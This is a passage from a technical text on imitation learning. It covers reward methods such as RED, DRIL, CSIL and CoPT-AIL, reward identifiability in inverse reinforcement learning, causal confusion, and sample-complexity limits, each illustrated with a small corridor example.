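The distance is easier to use for detecting failures than for training. A detector only has to separate ordinary runs from unusual ones, and the policy is not being trained to lower the distance. An agent trained on the distance will exploit any flaw in the ground cost, such as an encoder giving too little weight to an object. FLOAT can still make mistakes because it measures how unfamiliar a run is, so it might treat a new and better way to fold the towel as a failure.

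## Rewards from a learned imitation of the expert

Optimal transport needs a good ground cost, and adversarial methods must keep retraining their discriminator as the agent changes. A system can avoid both requirements by fitting a model to the demonstrations and then scoring the agent's steps by how well they agree with the model. Fitting the model uses only expert data, so the reward can be ready before the agent acts.

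### Predicting a random network

A neural network usually predicts badly on inputs unlike those it trained on. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) used this weakness to define a reward in *Random Expert Distillation*. Their method, RED, has three steps.

1. Create a *target network* with random weights and leave it untrained. It converts each state-action pair into an arbitrary list of numbers.
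2. Train a second network, the *predictor*, to output the same numbers for the expert's state-action pairs.
3. For any new pair, let L(s, a) be the squared distance between the two outputs, and pay the reward r(s, a) = exp(−σL(s, a)).

An engineer chooses the constant σ so that most of the expert's pairs get a reward close to 1. With σ = 2, an error of 0.02 gives a reward of 0.96 and an error of 1 gives a reward of 0.14. In the corridor, the predictor has trained on moving right from cell 2 but not on moving left, so moving left should produce a larger error and a lower reward. If the predictor copied the target network perfectly, the reward would be 1 everywhere, but Wang and colleagues found that ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy.

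RED estimates which pairs the expert might produce, not how often. This is enough for the original corridor expert, who always does the same thing in each cell. But the expert who pauses in cell 2 both stays there and moves right, so both actions earn a reward of about 1. An agent that never leaves cell 2 then collects as much reward as the expert. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in the extreme case where the expert is random enough to try everything, unlimited data makes the reward the same for every pair. They reply that cloning would work well with that much data, but the pause in cell 2 causes a problem after only one recording.

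The table compares RED with GAIL on simulated tasks with four demonstrations each, giving the average score and its standard deviation.

| Task | GAIL | RED |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,614 ± 7 | 3,626 ± 4 |
| Two-legged runner | 4,516 ± 549 | 3,072 ± 85 |
| Reaching arm | −32 ± 40 | −10 ± 5 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,878 ± 2,848 | 4,481 ± 21 |
| Four-legged robot | 3,187 ± 904 | 3,553 ± 349 |

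RED's scores varied less than GAIL's, probably because its reward stays fixed. But on the runner and the four-legged robot, RED had to start from a cloned policy, while GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suspect that GAIL's changing reward encourages more exploration.

Another test compared RED and GAIL on a simulated straight road with obstacles, using one human demonstration and starting every agent from a cloned policy. RED drove an average distance of 4,825 without a collision, out of a possible 7,485. Cloning alone reached 1,033 and GAIL 795, so adversarial training made the cloned policy worse. The GAIL agent often lost its ability to avoid an obstacle after the discriminator changed. RED had some help from an added penalty for ending an episode in an unfamiliar situation.

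### Disagreement among clones

Disagreement among several imitators of the same expert is another sign that a state is unfamiliar. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) draw several random samples from the demonstrations and clone a policy from each. At each step, their method, DRIL, calculates the variance of the probabilities these policies give to the agent's action. The reward is +1 if the variance is below a threshold and −1 if it is above. The threshold is near the top of the range measured on the expert's data, so almost all of the expert's steps would earn +1.

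A wrong action can also have low variance. In cell 2, every clone of the original expert gives moving left a probability near zero, so the variance is low and moving left earns +1 too. DRIL therefore alternates between reinforcement learning and ordinary cloning updates. The reward draws the agent back to familiar states, and cloning teaches it what to do there. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) similarly distinguishes RED, which models states and actions jointly, from DRIL, which models only the action given the state.

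Brantley and colleagues proved that DRIL's loss is at most 3uκεT above the expert's, where ε is the training error and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. κ is the smallest value of α/β over all sets of states. For a given set, α is the largest ratio of any policy's visits to the expert's visits at a state in the set, and β is the smallest variance among the clones at a state outside it.

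They calculate κ for a three-state problem in which cloning's loss can grow with the square of the horizon. The expert never visits the third state. With no data there, each clone's probability for the first of two actions is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Since α is at most 1 for the other two states, κ is at most about 12. A single mistake adds 1 to the loss in this problem, so DRIL's bound is 36εT, which is lower than cloning's bound of εT² for tasks longer than 36 steps.

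In 500 simulated trials of this problem, cloning did well on average but sometimes failed badly, while DRIL's loss stayed low every time, even with one demonstration. DRIL also outperformed cloning on most of six Atari games. But the calculation of β relies on the clones acting independently and at random in the third state. Neural networks trained on similar data may instead extrapolate in similar ways.

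SQIL needs neither a predictor nor clones. It gives a fixed reward of 1 for each expert step and 0 for each agent step, even when the agent repeats a demonstrated step exactly. Reddy interprets this as behavioural cloning with a penalty that favours sparse rewards and so takes later steps into account. SQIL was competitive with GAIL both on tasks with image inputs and on tasks with simpler ones.

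If training samples the expert's and the agent's steps equally, the average reward for a pair is ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_A), which is also the optimal output of GAIL's discriminator. This average falls when the agent repeats a step too often, although the labels never change. An agent that stayed too long in cell 2 would therefore earn less for staying there. RED and DRIL lack this correction, but they can reward a new state for resembling the demonstrations, whereas SQIL relies on its value network to generalise from exact labels.

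### The log-probability of an action

A single cloned policy can also provide a reward: the logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's action. The justification starts from an assumption about the expert. A *soft-optimal* expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, so it usually chooses good actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. Let Q(s, a) be the total that it can expect after taking action a in state s, including later bonuses, and let V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all actions. Its policy is then

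π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and so log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Since Q is the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state,

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where E is the average over possible next states. The V terms are reward shaping, like the h terms in AIRL, so the log-probability ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

Suppose the expert is in cell 3 with one move left, and finishing in cell 4 earns 1 while finishing elsewhere earns 0. Q is 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left or staying, so V is log(e + 2), or about 1.55. The expert moves right with probability 0.58 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.21. The logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.55 and −1.55, and they differ by exactly 1, which is the reward for moving right.

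Cloning can estimate the expert's log-probabilities at the start, from expert data alone, whereas AIRL's discriminator yields them only after adversarial training succeeds. Researchers have also used the relationship between log-probabilities and rewards to obtain rewards from language models.

### Improving a clone without erasing it

A cloned policy often deteriorates as soon as adversarial training begins, even though the training is meant to improve it. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, call this "unlearning". They started two earlier methods from a cloned policy and found that the randomly initialised rewards quickly erased its benefit.

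Their own method, CSIL, begins with a reward for which the clone is already the best policy:

r(s, a) = α × [log π(a | s) − log p(a | s)].

π is the clone, p gives every action the same probability, and α sets the scale. Suppose the clone moves right from cell 2 with probability 0.9 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.05. With α = 1, moving right earns log(0.9 × 3) = 0.99 and each other action earns log(0.05 × 3) = −1.90. A clone that has seen no data from the storeroom should give each action there a probability of 1/3, so every action there earns 0. The agent can then earn more by returning to the corridor and taking the correct actions.

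Reinforcement learning with a variety bonus of strength α would not change the clone. CSIL therefore uses a weaker bonus, so the policy can improve by choosing actions that lead to better states. It also trains the value network on the demonstrations beforehand and penalises the policy for moving far from the clone.

Watson and colleagues compared the clone, GAIL and CSIL in a small simulated problem with one goal and one forbidden state. All three matched the expert's score of 1.237 in the original environment. With random disturbances added, the expert scored 0.052, CSIL 0.044, GAIL 0.043 and the clone 0.002. CSIL also matched or outperformed cloning on tasks for a simulated robot hand whose 27 dimensions made adversarial training unstable.

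CSIL could solve some control tasks with one demonstration, even when the clone performed badly. But in an assembly task with camera images, where cloning failed despite many demonstrations, CSIL failed too. Watson and colleagues had no reliable way to tell beforehand whether a clone would make a good reward. In tasks that ended on success, they had to subtract a constant from the reward to remove the usual bias towards long episodes.

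In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied an improved version to pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots. They kept pi-0.5 fixed and trained a small policy alongside it. The robot carried out the average of the two policies' actions, and the small policy's initial log-probabilities provided the reward. They also tried training the small policy only to correct pi-0.5, but the resulting reward distinguished expert from agent behaviour less clearly, probably because it modelled pi-0.5's errors instead of the task.

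On six simulated manipulation tasks, the averaging version was the only method that never fell below pi-0.5's original performance. Its success rate rose from 14% to 92% on threading but hardly improved on a long assembly task. On a physical robot that had to push a cube along a track, the method succeeded almost every time after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of practice. Pi-0.5 trained on the same amount of additional expert data succeeded only about 50% of the time. In the simulated tasks, the system also received a success signal that ended the episode, so the demonstrations were not its only source of information about the goal.

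### Pretraining the reward as well

CSIL largely keeps its first reward. In their 2026 work on co-pretraining, Xu and colleagues use the same log-probabilities to initialize adversarial training, which then keeps updating both the policy and the reward. They also explain why a cloned policy alone helps so little. After n rounds, their bound on the imitation gap still includes two errors from initialization.

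- The *reward error* is the expert's lead over the initial policy under the true reward, minus its lead under the initial reward, divided by n.
- The *policy error* depends on how much the expert's and the initial policy's action probabilities differ in the states the expert visits. It also shrinks with n.

The rest of the bound comes from having a limited number of demonstrations and from the policy updates themselves.

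Suppose the clone behaves like agent A and the true reward is 1 for each step in cell 4, so the expert's lead is 2. If the randomly chosen initial reward gives 1 for each step in cell 2, the expert gets 1 and the agent gets 4, so the expert's lead is −3 and the reward error is 5/n. Cloning the policy more accurately would reduce the policy error, but the first update would still train the agent to stay in cell 2.

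The theoretical algorithm then chooses the best reward from scratch, so a bad initial reward directly affects only one update. The practical version changes the reward network in small steps, so a bad initial reward could do more damage than the bound suggests.

The remedy, CoPT-AIL, needs only one round of cloning. It uses the clone as the initial policy and copies its log-probabilities into a separate reward network. Xu and colleagues proved that the reward error is then at most on the order of

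C N K T² / (m n),

ignoring logarithmic factors, for N states, K actions, T steps and m demonstrations. C is the largest ratio, over all states and time steps, between how often the clone and the expert visit a state. The clone's compounding errors do not directly spoil the reward, because the reward judges one action at a time. They do matter through C, since a clone that drifts away visits states that the expert hardly ever does.

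Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks with 10 or 20 demonstrations each. It learned at least as fast as earlier methods on every task, and on four it needed far less practice to approach the expert's performance. When they pretrained only the policy, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining, and it became unstable on two tasks. This comparison supports their explanation more directly than the bound does, though each method had only three training runs per task.

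They also measured the reward error before dividing by the number of rounds, expressed per time step. Values near zero are better.

| Task | Reward copied from the clone | Random reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | 1.51 | 56.76 |
| Walker, running | 1.49 | 52.44 |
| Cart and pole | −10.77 | 2.69 |
| Hopper, hopping | 0.63 | 35.21 |
| Hopper, standing | 1.84 | 7.30 |
| Spinning with a finger | 1.93 | 27.66 |

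Copying the clone reduced the error on five of the six tasks. On the cart and pole, it greatly overstated the expert's lead, but CoPT-AIL still learned quickly. The benefit may also be smaller than it appears in the table. The true reward in these tasks is at most 1 per simulation step, so an error above 50 must come mostly from the scale of the random network's outputs. A random reward with smaller outputs would be a fairer comparison.

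### Where the imitation has no data

A model of the expert is most accurate near the demonstrations, but exploration takes the agent elsewhere. For example, CSIL should give a reward of 0 in the storeroom, but that requires the clone to be completely uncertain there. Watson and colleagues found that when actions are continuous, ordinary networks typically assign high probability to an action at the edge of the permitted range instead. The log-probability then gives that action an unjustified high reward, which reinforcement learning can exploit.

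They reduced the problem with a wide final layer of periodic functions, which brings the policy back towards equal action probabilities in states far from the data. This works only approximately, so they sometimes also adjusted the reward using the agent's new experience. CoPT-AIL makes such adjustments throughout training, but its starting guarantee still weakens in unfamiliar places. For example, if the clone spends one step in a hundred in the storeroom and the expert spends one in a million, C is at least 10,000.

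DRIL depends on its clones disagreeing in such states. Five networks that have learned to move right in the corridor might all predict moving right in the storeroom too. Their agreement would earn the agent +1, although none of them has data about that room.

Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, found this kind of failure in CarRacing, a driving game with camera images. They used five clones and demonstrations from two trained experts that each scored about 900. One expert often chose actions outside the permitted range, which the system clipped to the limits, while the other always stayed within it. For each set of demonstrations, the table gives the best clone's score, the highest score reached during DRIL training, and that same run's score after about 3 million steps.

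| Demonstrations | Best clone | Best point with DRIL | Same run at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clipped actions | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20, clipped actions | 758 | 802 | 218 |
| 1, actions within range | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20, actions within range | 794 | 738 | 267 |

DRIL improved on the best clone by 61% and 112% with one demonstration, but all four runs later declined, and only one was still better than the best clone at the end of training. The researchers used the game's true score to find the best points, which a system without a true reward could not do. Each setting had a single training run, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

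When an agent's actions always stayed within the permitted range, its reward was close to +1 on most steps, even when the car drove badly or left the track. The agent can learn almost nothing from such a reward, but continued updates still move it away from the clone. The formula for continuous actions may add to the problem because it multiplies the clones' disagreement by the size of the agent's action, so a car that doesn't steer, accelerate or brake earns +1 anywhere.

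Agents with more variable actions sometimes received −1 and declined too, so a constant reward cannot be the whole explanation for the decline. Petrazzini and Antonelo also tried larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward, but none stopped it.

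## Which behaviour the comparison can single out as good

DRIL's reward in the racing game was close to +1 on most steps, even when the car left the track. If all runs last equally long, a constant reward fits any demonstrations, because every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. Ng and Russell addressed this problem in 2000, in one of the first machine learning papers on inverse reinforcement learning. Among the rewards that fit the expert, they chose the one under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This choice isn't evidence that the expert has the same reward.

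A high resemblance score can therefore mean very different things, depending on what the designers already know or assume about the expert.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Constant rewards are easy to rule out, but reward shaping produces endless alternatives that are not constant. Let Φ be any function that gives a number for each state, and change the reward at step t to

r′ = r(s_t, a_t) + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t),

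where Φ counts as 0 once the run is over. Over a run of T steps, the added terms come to

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_T)] = −Φ(s₁).

When the shaping terms are summed along a trajectory, everything cancels except the value of Φ at the starting state, which the policy does not choose. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. With discounting, the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the terms cancel in the same way.

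In the corridor, let Φ be the cell number. The agent now gets an extra point for each move right, loses one for each move left, and loses points equal to its cell number at the last step. The expert's extra points are 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 4 = 0, and agent A's are 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 0. Without the final deduction, the expert would gain 4 points and agent A only 2, so the gap between them would change.

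Shaping also preserves the exact difference between any two policies' returns. Xu and colleagues rely on this in their work on co-pretraining, where a system can close the imitation gap with a shaped version of the true reward instead of the original.

If the expert always acts optimally, even more rewards fit its behaviour. Lindner and colleagues describe every reward that fits such an expert as a shaping term minus a penalty of zero or more on each action the expert never takes. In the corridor, the penalty for moving left from cell 2 could be a hundredth of a point or a million points, and the recordings would be the same, so perfect demonstrations don't show how serious a mistake is.

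A soft-optimal expert, who sometimes chooses worse actions, gives more away, because the frequency of a mistake indicates its cost. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains unknown. Choose any list of numbers v, one for each state. Exactly one reward then makes the observed policy soft-optimal with v as its value function:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

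The corridor has five cells and three actions, so its reward consists of 15 numbers. The expert's policy supplies only ten independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each cell add up to 1. The other five are the values in v, which remain free even if the observer knows the policy perfectly, so recording the same expert for longer cannot determine them.

Setting v to zero leaves the log-probability, which is the reward CoPT-AIL takes from its clone. Under this reward, each action's score already includes everything the action leads to later, so a short-sighted agent could follow the reward and still behave like the expert, as long as the environment stays the same.

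### What a second expert adds

Cao and colleagues also proved that a second expert can resolve the ambiguity in the reward. The two experts must have the same reward but differ in how their environments respond or in how much they discount the future. A shaping term that cancels for one expert then generally does not cancel for the other.

Suppose a patient and an impatient person both walk the corridor. If the reward is in cell 4, the impatient person has a weaker preference for moving right from cell 0, because the reward is four moves away. If each move right were rewarding in itself, their preferences would differ much less. Both explanations fit one person's behaviour, so telling them apart requires comparing the two people.

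According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two experts' demonstrations fail to identify the reward if one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second can turn the reward into the same new reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for this condition. Each state-action pair gives one equation relating the two experts' value functions. With n states there are 2n unknown values, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent.

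For two discount rates in one environment, the test simplifies to whether the differences between the actions' effects include n − 1 independent ones. In the corridor, moving right instead of staying changes the next cell from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 or 3 to 4. These four differences are independent, so the patient and the impatient walker are enough.

Rolland and colleagues ran the general test on 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed. They also recovered the reward up to a constant in a grid of 100 cells, using either two levels of random disturbance or two discount rates. But they assumed they knew the experts' exact policies. Real recordings give only estimates of those policies, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimates can matter a great deal when the equations are close to dependent.

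In some environments, no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward. Suppose a lamp in the corridor turns on and off regardless of what anyone does. An extra point for every step with the lamp on raises every policy's return by the same amount, so no behaviour can reveal whether the expert's reward includes this point. Rolland and colleagues proved that any such independent variable, like the weather or a stock market, makes the full reward unidentifiable.

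The undetermined part of the reward may not matter, however. In a grid where wind pushed the agent around, the researchers could not recover the reward, but a reward that fitted four experts under different wind patterns still produced the optimal policy under a new pattern. Their condition for this transfer is that watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. The guarantee covers only the new environment for which the condition was checked. If someone later put a switch on the corridor lamp, the undetermined reward for light would affect what the agent does.

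Outside knowledge can replace additional experts. In a model of a company's investment decisions with 400 states, two experts supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), they could recover it exactly. A related method from economics assumes that the reward for one "anchor" action in each state is already known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) traces this method to Magnac and Thesmar. In the corridor, knowing the reward for staying in each cell would supply the five missing numbers.

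### Visits, return and reward

Researchers use resemblance to the expert for three aims, and a method can achieve one without achieving the others.

| Aim | What it requires | Must the system find the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the expert's visits | Enough demonstrations to estimate the visits, and an agent able to reproduce them | No |
| Earn the expert's return | A set of candidate rewards that includes the true one or a shaped version of it | No |
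| Recover a reward for a changed environment | An assumption about how the expert chooses, plus varied experts or limits on the reward | Yes, at least the parts that matter there |

An agent can match the expert's visits without a theory of what the expert wants. Doing so also guarantees the agent the expert's return if the true reward depends only on the visits being compared. An agent that matches only visits to states may still waste fuel if the reward also depends on how much fuel each action uses. Earning the expert's return is easier than matching its visits when several kinds of behaviour are equally good, because the agent may choose any of them.

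Recovering a reward for use elsewhere is the hardest task. A shaped reward fails at it because whether its extra points and deductions cancel depends on where each action leads. If someone rewires the corridor so that "right" moves the agent left, an extra point for the command "right" no longer has a matching deduction.

AIRL, the adversarial method with a reward inside its discriminator, aims to remove this shaping. Its guarantee has four conditions, which Kang lists and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states in a similar theorem:

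- the true reward depends only on the state
- each action has a certain result
- the states are sufficiently connected
- training reaches its exact optimum.

The third condition, *decomposability*, requires every pair of states to be connected by a chain of links. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The original corridor meets this condition because from cell 0 the agent can stay or move to cell 1, which links those two cells, and the same holds for each later pair of neighbouring cells.

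Now suppose that the agent has to change cell at every step. It then alternates between even and odd cells, and no link joins the two groups. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 9 from the reward for every even cell and adding 10 for every odd cell has no effect on behaviour, because the change adds −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0 over each pair of steps starting from cell 0. When the true reward is 1 in cell 4, the altered reward is −8 there and 10 in cells 1 and 3. If the agent is later allowed to stand still, the altered reward makes it walk to cell 1 and stay there.

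Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward in small test environments, but later authors found their condition, decomposability, incomplete. Cao and colleagues point out that an environment with random transitions and only one action can satisfy it, even though an expert with no choices reveals nothing about the reward. They proved a corrected version, which also covers random environments that offer enough different actions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes other cases that satisfy decomposability but in which AIRL fails, and proposes a test based on rank instead. *f-IRL* (2020), which learns a reward by matching the expert's visits to states, relies on the original condition.

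GAIL trains the agent to match the expert's visits rather than to recover a reward. Its optimal discriminator outputs ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_A), which depends only on how often the expert and the agent visit each state-action pair, so it doesn't measure how good an action is. If the expert slips in 1% of steps and the agent learns to match all of the expert's visits, including the slips, a slip gets the same 1/2 as the best move in the task. The reward is then constant, and every policy is optimal under it.

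Before that point, the discriminator can even penalise improvement. An agent that walks straight to the destination, cell 4, spends four times as long there as the expert, who paused in cell 2 to look around. D is therefore 1/5 in cell 4 and 4/5 in cell 2, so the GAIL reward is 0.22 in cell 4 and 1.61 in cell 2.

### Learning which answers are correct

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, and a student needs to write only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a theory for such tasks with language models in mind. In the theory's simplest form, the learner sees a series of questions, each with one correct answer from a demonstrator. It also has a finite list of possible *graders*, which are rules that mark any answer right or wrong. The learner assumes that the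 true grader is on the list, but assumes nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

Fitting a policy to the demonstrations can fail badly here. Suppose the demonstrator always gives answer A. The true grader accepts A and ten other answers, while a false grader accepts A and nine answers that the true grader rejects. For each grader, a natural method takes the policy that chooses evenly among the accepted answers, then keeps whichever policy makes the demonstrations most probable. The false grader's policy gives A with probability 1/10 and the true grader's with probability 1/11, so the method keeps the false grader's policy however many demonstrations there are. That policy gives a wrong answer nine times out of ten.

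Joshi and colleagues' rule works as follows.

1. Give every grader a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the graders that accept each answer, and give the answer with the highest total.
3. When the demonstrated answer arrives, delete every grader that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each grader that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own. Leave the others unchanged.

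In the example, both graders accept A and only one accepts any other answer, so the learner gives A from the start.

With M graders, the learner makes at most log₂ M mistakes, even though it is never told whether its own answers were right. The total weight of the graders never rises. Because the learner chose the answer with the most support, the graders that reject it but accept the demonstrated answer cannot outweigh those that do the opposite, so the doubling adds no more weight than the deletion removes. The true grader is never deleted, and its weight doubles after every mistake. After k mistakes its weight is 2^k, which cannot exceed the starting total of M.

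With 1,024 graders, the rule makes at most ten mistakes, however many questions follow. Without the doubling, some lists of 1,024 graders lead to at least 511 mistakes. If the learner may submit three answers and needs only one to be right, a version of the rule makes at most five mistakes.

To answer new questions after m demonstrations, the learner picks one of its m earlier versions at random each time. Its error rate is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most on the order of

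(log M + log(1/δ)) / m.

If the demonstrator scores Δ below the best possible on average, the learner's shortfall relative to the demonstrator includes an extra term that grows with √(Δ/m).

These guarantees are far from practical for a neural network. A grader with N parameters of 32 bits each can take up to 2^(32N) forms, so the bound is informative only when demonstrations far outnumber parameters. A direct implementation would also have to store a weight for every form. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a workable approximation would beat ordinary fine-tuning.

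Joshi and colleagues' argument against matching the demonstrator's distribution applies to any algorithm. Suppose that every answer to every question is correct. A learner can then be right without any data, but if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations can show which answers the demonstrator would prefer on all the new ones. Matching the demonstrator is therefore harder than being right. Even where opinions differ, they would rather have one answer that expresses the uncertainty than random answers in the demonstrator's proportions.

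Their rule still resembles the adversarial loop, because it repeatedly finds a reward that separates the learner from the demonstrator and then adjusts the learner's answers. That reward need not be the true one or even explain the demonstrations. It is used to keep the learner from doing badly under any grader that could still be true. If every grader on the list of candidates leaves out a requirement, the learner may fail to meet it.

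### Differences that do not matter

A comparison can reward any difference between the expert's data and the agent's, including one unrelated to the task. Suppose the corridor lamp was on in 90% of the expert's recordings and 10% of the agent's, and the agent already visits each cell as often as the expert. The best discriminator then outputs 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.1 when it is off, in every cell. GAIL's reward is therefore 2.30 with the lamp on and 0.11 with it off.

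If the agent cannot control the lamp, it learns nothing from this reward. If cell 0 has a switch, the agent has a strong incentive to abandon a perfect route and go back to turn on the light.

This happened in Xu and Denil's tests, where GAIL's discriminator memorised details of particular expert recordings. In the table-top game Klask, the different speed limits were an even simpler shortcut.

*Causal confusion* is a related problem in cloning. A car's dashboard may have a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Since braking usually lasts for several video frames, the light in one frame predicts braking in the next very well. A clone that relies on the light will predict the recorded actions well, but on the road it will not brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until someone brakes.

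De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine tested this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They added the expert's previous action to the screen in several Atari games and trained clones on the altered images. These clones predicted the expert's actions well but played worse than clones trained without this information. The Klask researchers hid the peg's speed from their clones to guard against a similar shortcut.

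Acting in the environment can expose this error, since a car that never brakes soon reaches situations the expert avoided, which a discriminator can penalise. A reward taken from the clone's log-probabilities would not correct the error at first, because it would give a low score to braking while the light is off, the action the agent needs to learn.

### When the expert may be irrational

The theorems about several experts all assume that each expert tends to choose better actions more often. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann examine what happens without this assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns what someone wants into what they do. An observer sees only the policy and must infer both from it.

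Suppose a person walks to cell 2 of the corridor and stops there, as agent A did. At least four explanations fit.

- The person wants to be in cell 2 and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid cell 2 and always chooses the worst possible plan.
- The person wants nothing and walks to cell 2 out of habit.
- The person wants to reach cell 4 but tends to give up halfway.

Watching the person in more environments does not reveal whether they are maximising a reward or minimising its negative, because both lead to the same actions everywhere. A helper who picks the wrong explanation will work towards the outcome that the person likes least.

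Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation also fails. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, so it cannot be much simpler than a description of that policy. The habit explanation adds only a reward of zero to the policy. A perfect planner needs only a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the perverse planner needs the same reward with its sign reversed. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account has to describe human goals and weaknesses in detail, so a preference for simplicity may count against it.

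This argument matters when a system has to recover the expert's goals or do better than the expert. An agent that only matches the expert's visits is unaffected, because it copies the giving up along with the walking and never has to decide which the expert intended.

Identification becomes possible again if the designers add assumptions, which must come from something other than the behaviour. The most common is soft-optimality, which rules out the perverse planner from the start and treats giving up halfway as a preference or a random slip. Rolland and colleagues accept that people do not follow this model. Their results extend to a wider family of models that replace the bonus for varied actions with other mathematical penalties, but the expert must still be optimal once the penalty is included.

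Even if people are soft-optimal, their behaviour doesn't show which psychological process produced it. Kang proves that two standard models produce identical data. In one, people value variety in their actions, and in the other they respond to private influences that the observer cannot see. The ambiguity is harmless here because both models assign the same reward to the same behaviour.

Another reply is to learn the expert's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), but still needed some assumption, such as that the expert is close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. However, it required approximate planning, which reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it.

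Joshi and colleagues avoid the question by starting from demonstrations that are already correct. The learner then doesn't need to explain why the demonstrator chose them, but someone has to know they are correct before training begins.

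## How the number and quality of demonstrations limit the result

Few recorded demonstrations are guaranteed to be correct. They can show the task done badly, be too few, or leave out situations that the agent will meet. Recording the same people for longer provides more demonstrations and may cover some of the missing situations, but it does not make those people better at the task.

### How fast the error falls

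Suppose a task has N states, K actions and T steps, and the learner has m demonstrations. The reward at each step is at most 1, so the imitation gap cannot exceed T. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that cloning a deterministic expert leaves an expected gap of at most order T²N/m.

1. The clone acts as the expert would in every state that the recordings contain, so it can err only in a state they lack.
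2. If the expert is in a certain state with probability p at some step, all m recordings miss that state with probability (1 − p)^m. The state therefore adds p(1 − p)^m to the chance of an error, which is at most 0.37/m whatever p is.
3. Over N states, the chance of an error at any one step is at most 0.37N/m.
4. By the same sum as for the storeroom, the expected loss is at most 0.37N/m × T(T + 1)/2.

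This calculation allows the expert to follow a different policy at each time step. Foster and colleagues obtained slower growth by assuming that the expert follows the same policy at every step.

Without such assumptions, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can improve on T²N/m by more than a constant factor. The same limit applies to a learner that can query the expert during m practice episodes, as DAgger does. DAgger's better guarantee does not apply because, in the worst case, even the expert cannot recover from the agent's mistakes.

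Knowing how the environment responds to actions helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' MIMIC-MD algorithm copies the expert in the recorded states and elsewhere chooses actions that bring its visits close to the expert's. Its gap is at most the smaller of T√(N/m) and T^(3/2)N/m, up to constants.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, asked why adversarial methods can match an expert over a thousand steps from a single recording. They analysed a version that minimises the total difference between the agent's and the expert's visits at each step. Its gap also grows in proportion to T in the worst case, but in tasks where a wrong action leads to a state with no reward and no way out, the gap is at most on the order of √(N/m), and never more than about 1, however long the task is.

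The table gives the values of these formulas for 10 states and 1,000 demonstrations. The formulas leave out constants, so the values show how the limits grow but do not predict actual losses.

| Method | Limit on the gap | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | T²N/m | 1 | 100 |
| MIMIC-MD, known environment | Smaller of T√(N/m) and T^(3/2)N/m | 0.3 | 10 |
| Adversarial, worst case | T√(N/m) | 1 | 10 |
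| Adversarial, mistakes are final | √(N/m) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At 100 steps, the upper limit on cloning's loss equals the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. However, a hundred times as many demonstrations would make this limit a hundred times smaller, and the adversarial method's limit only ten times smaller. For this task, cloning has the lower limit once the number of demonstrations, m, exceeds T²N, or 100,000.

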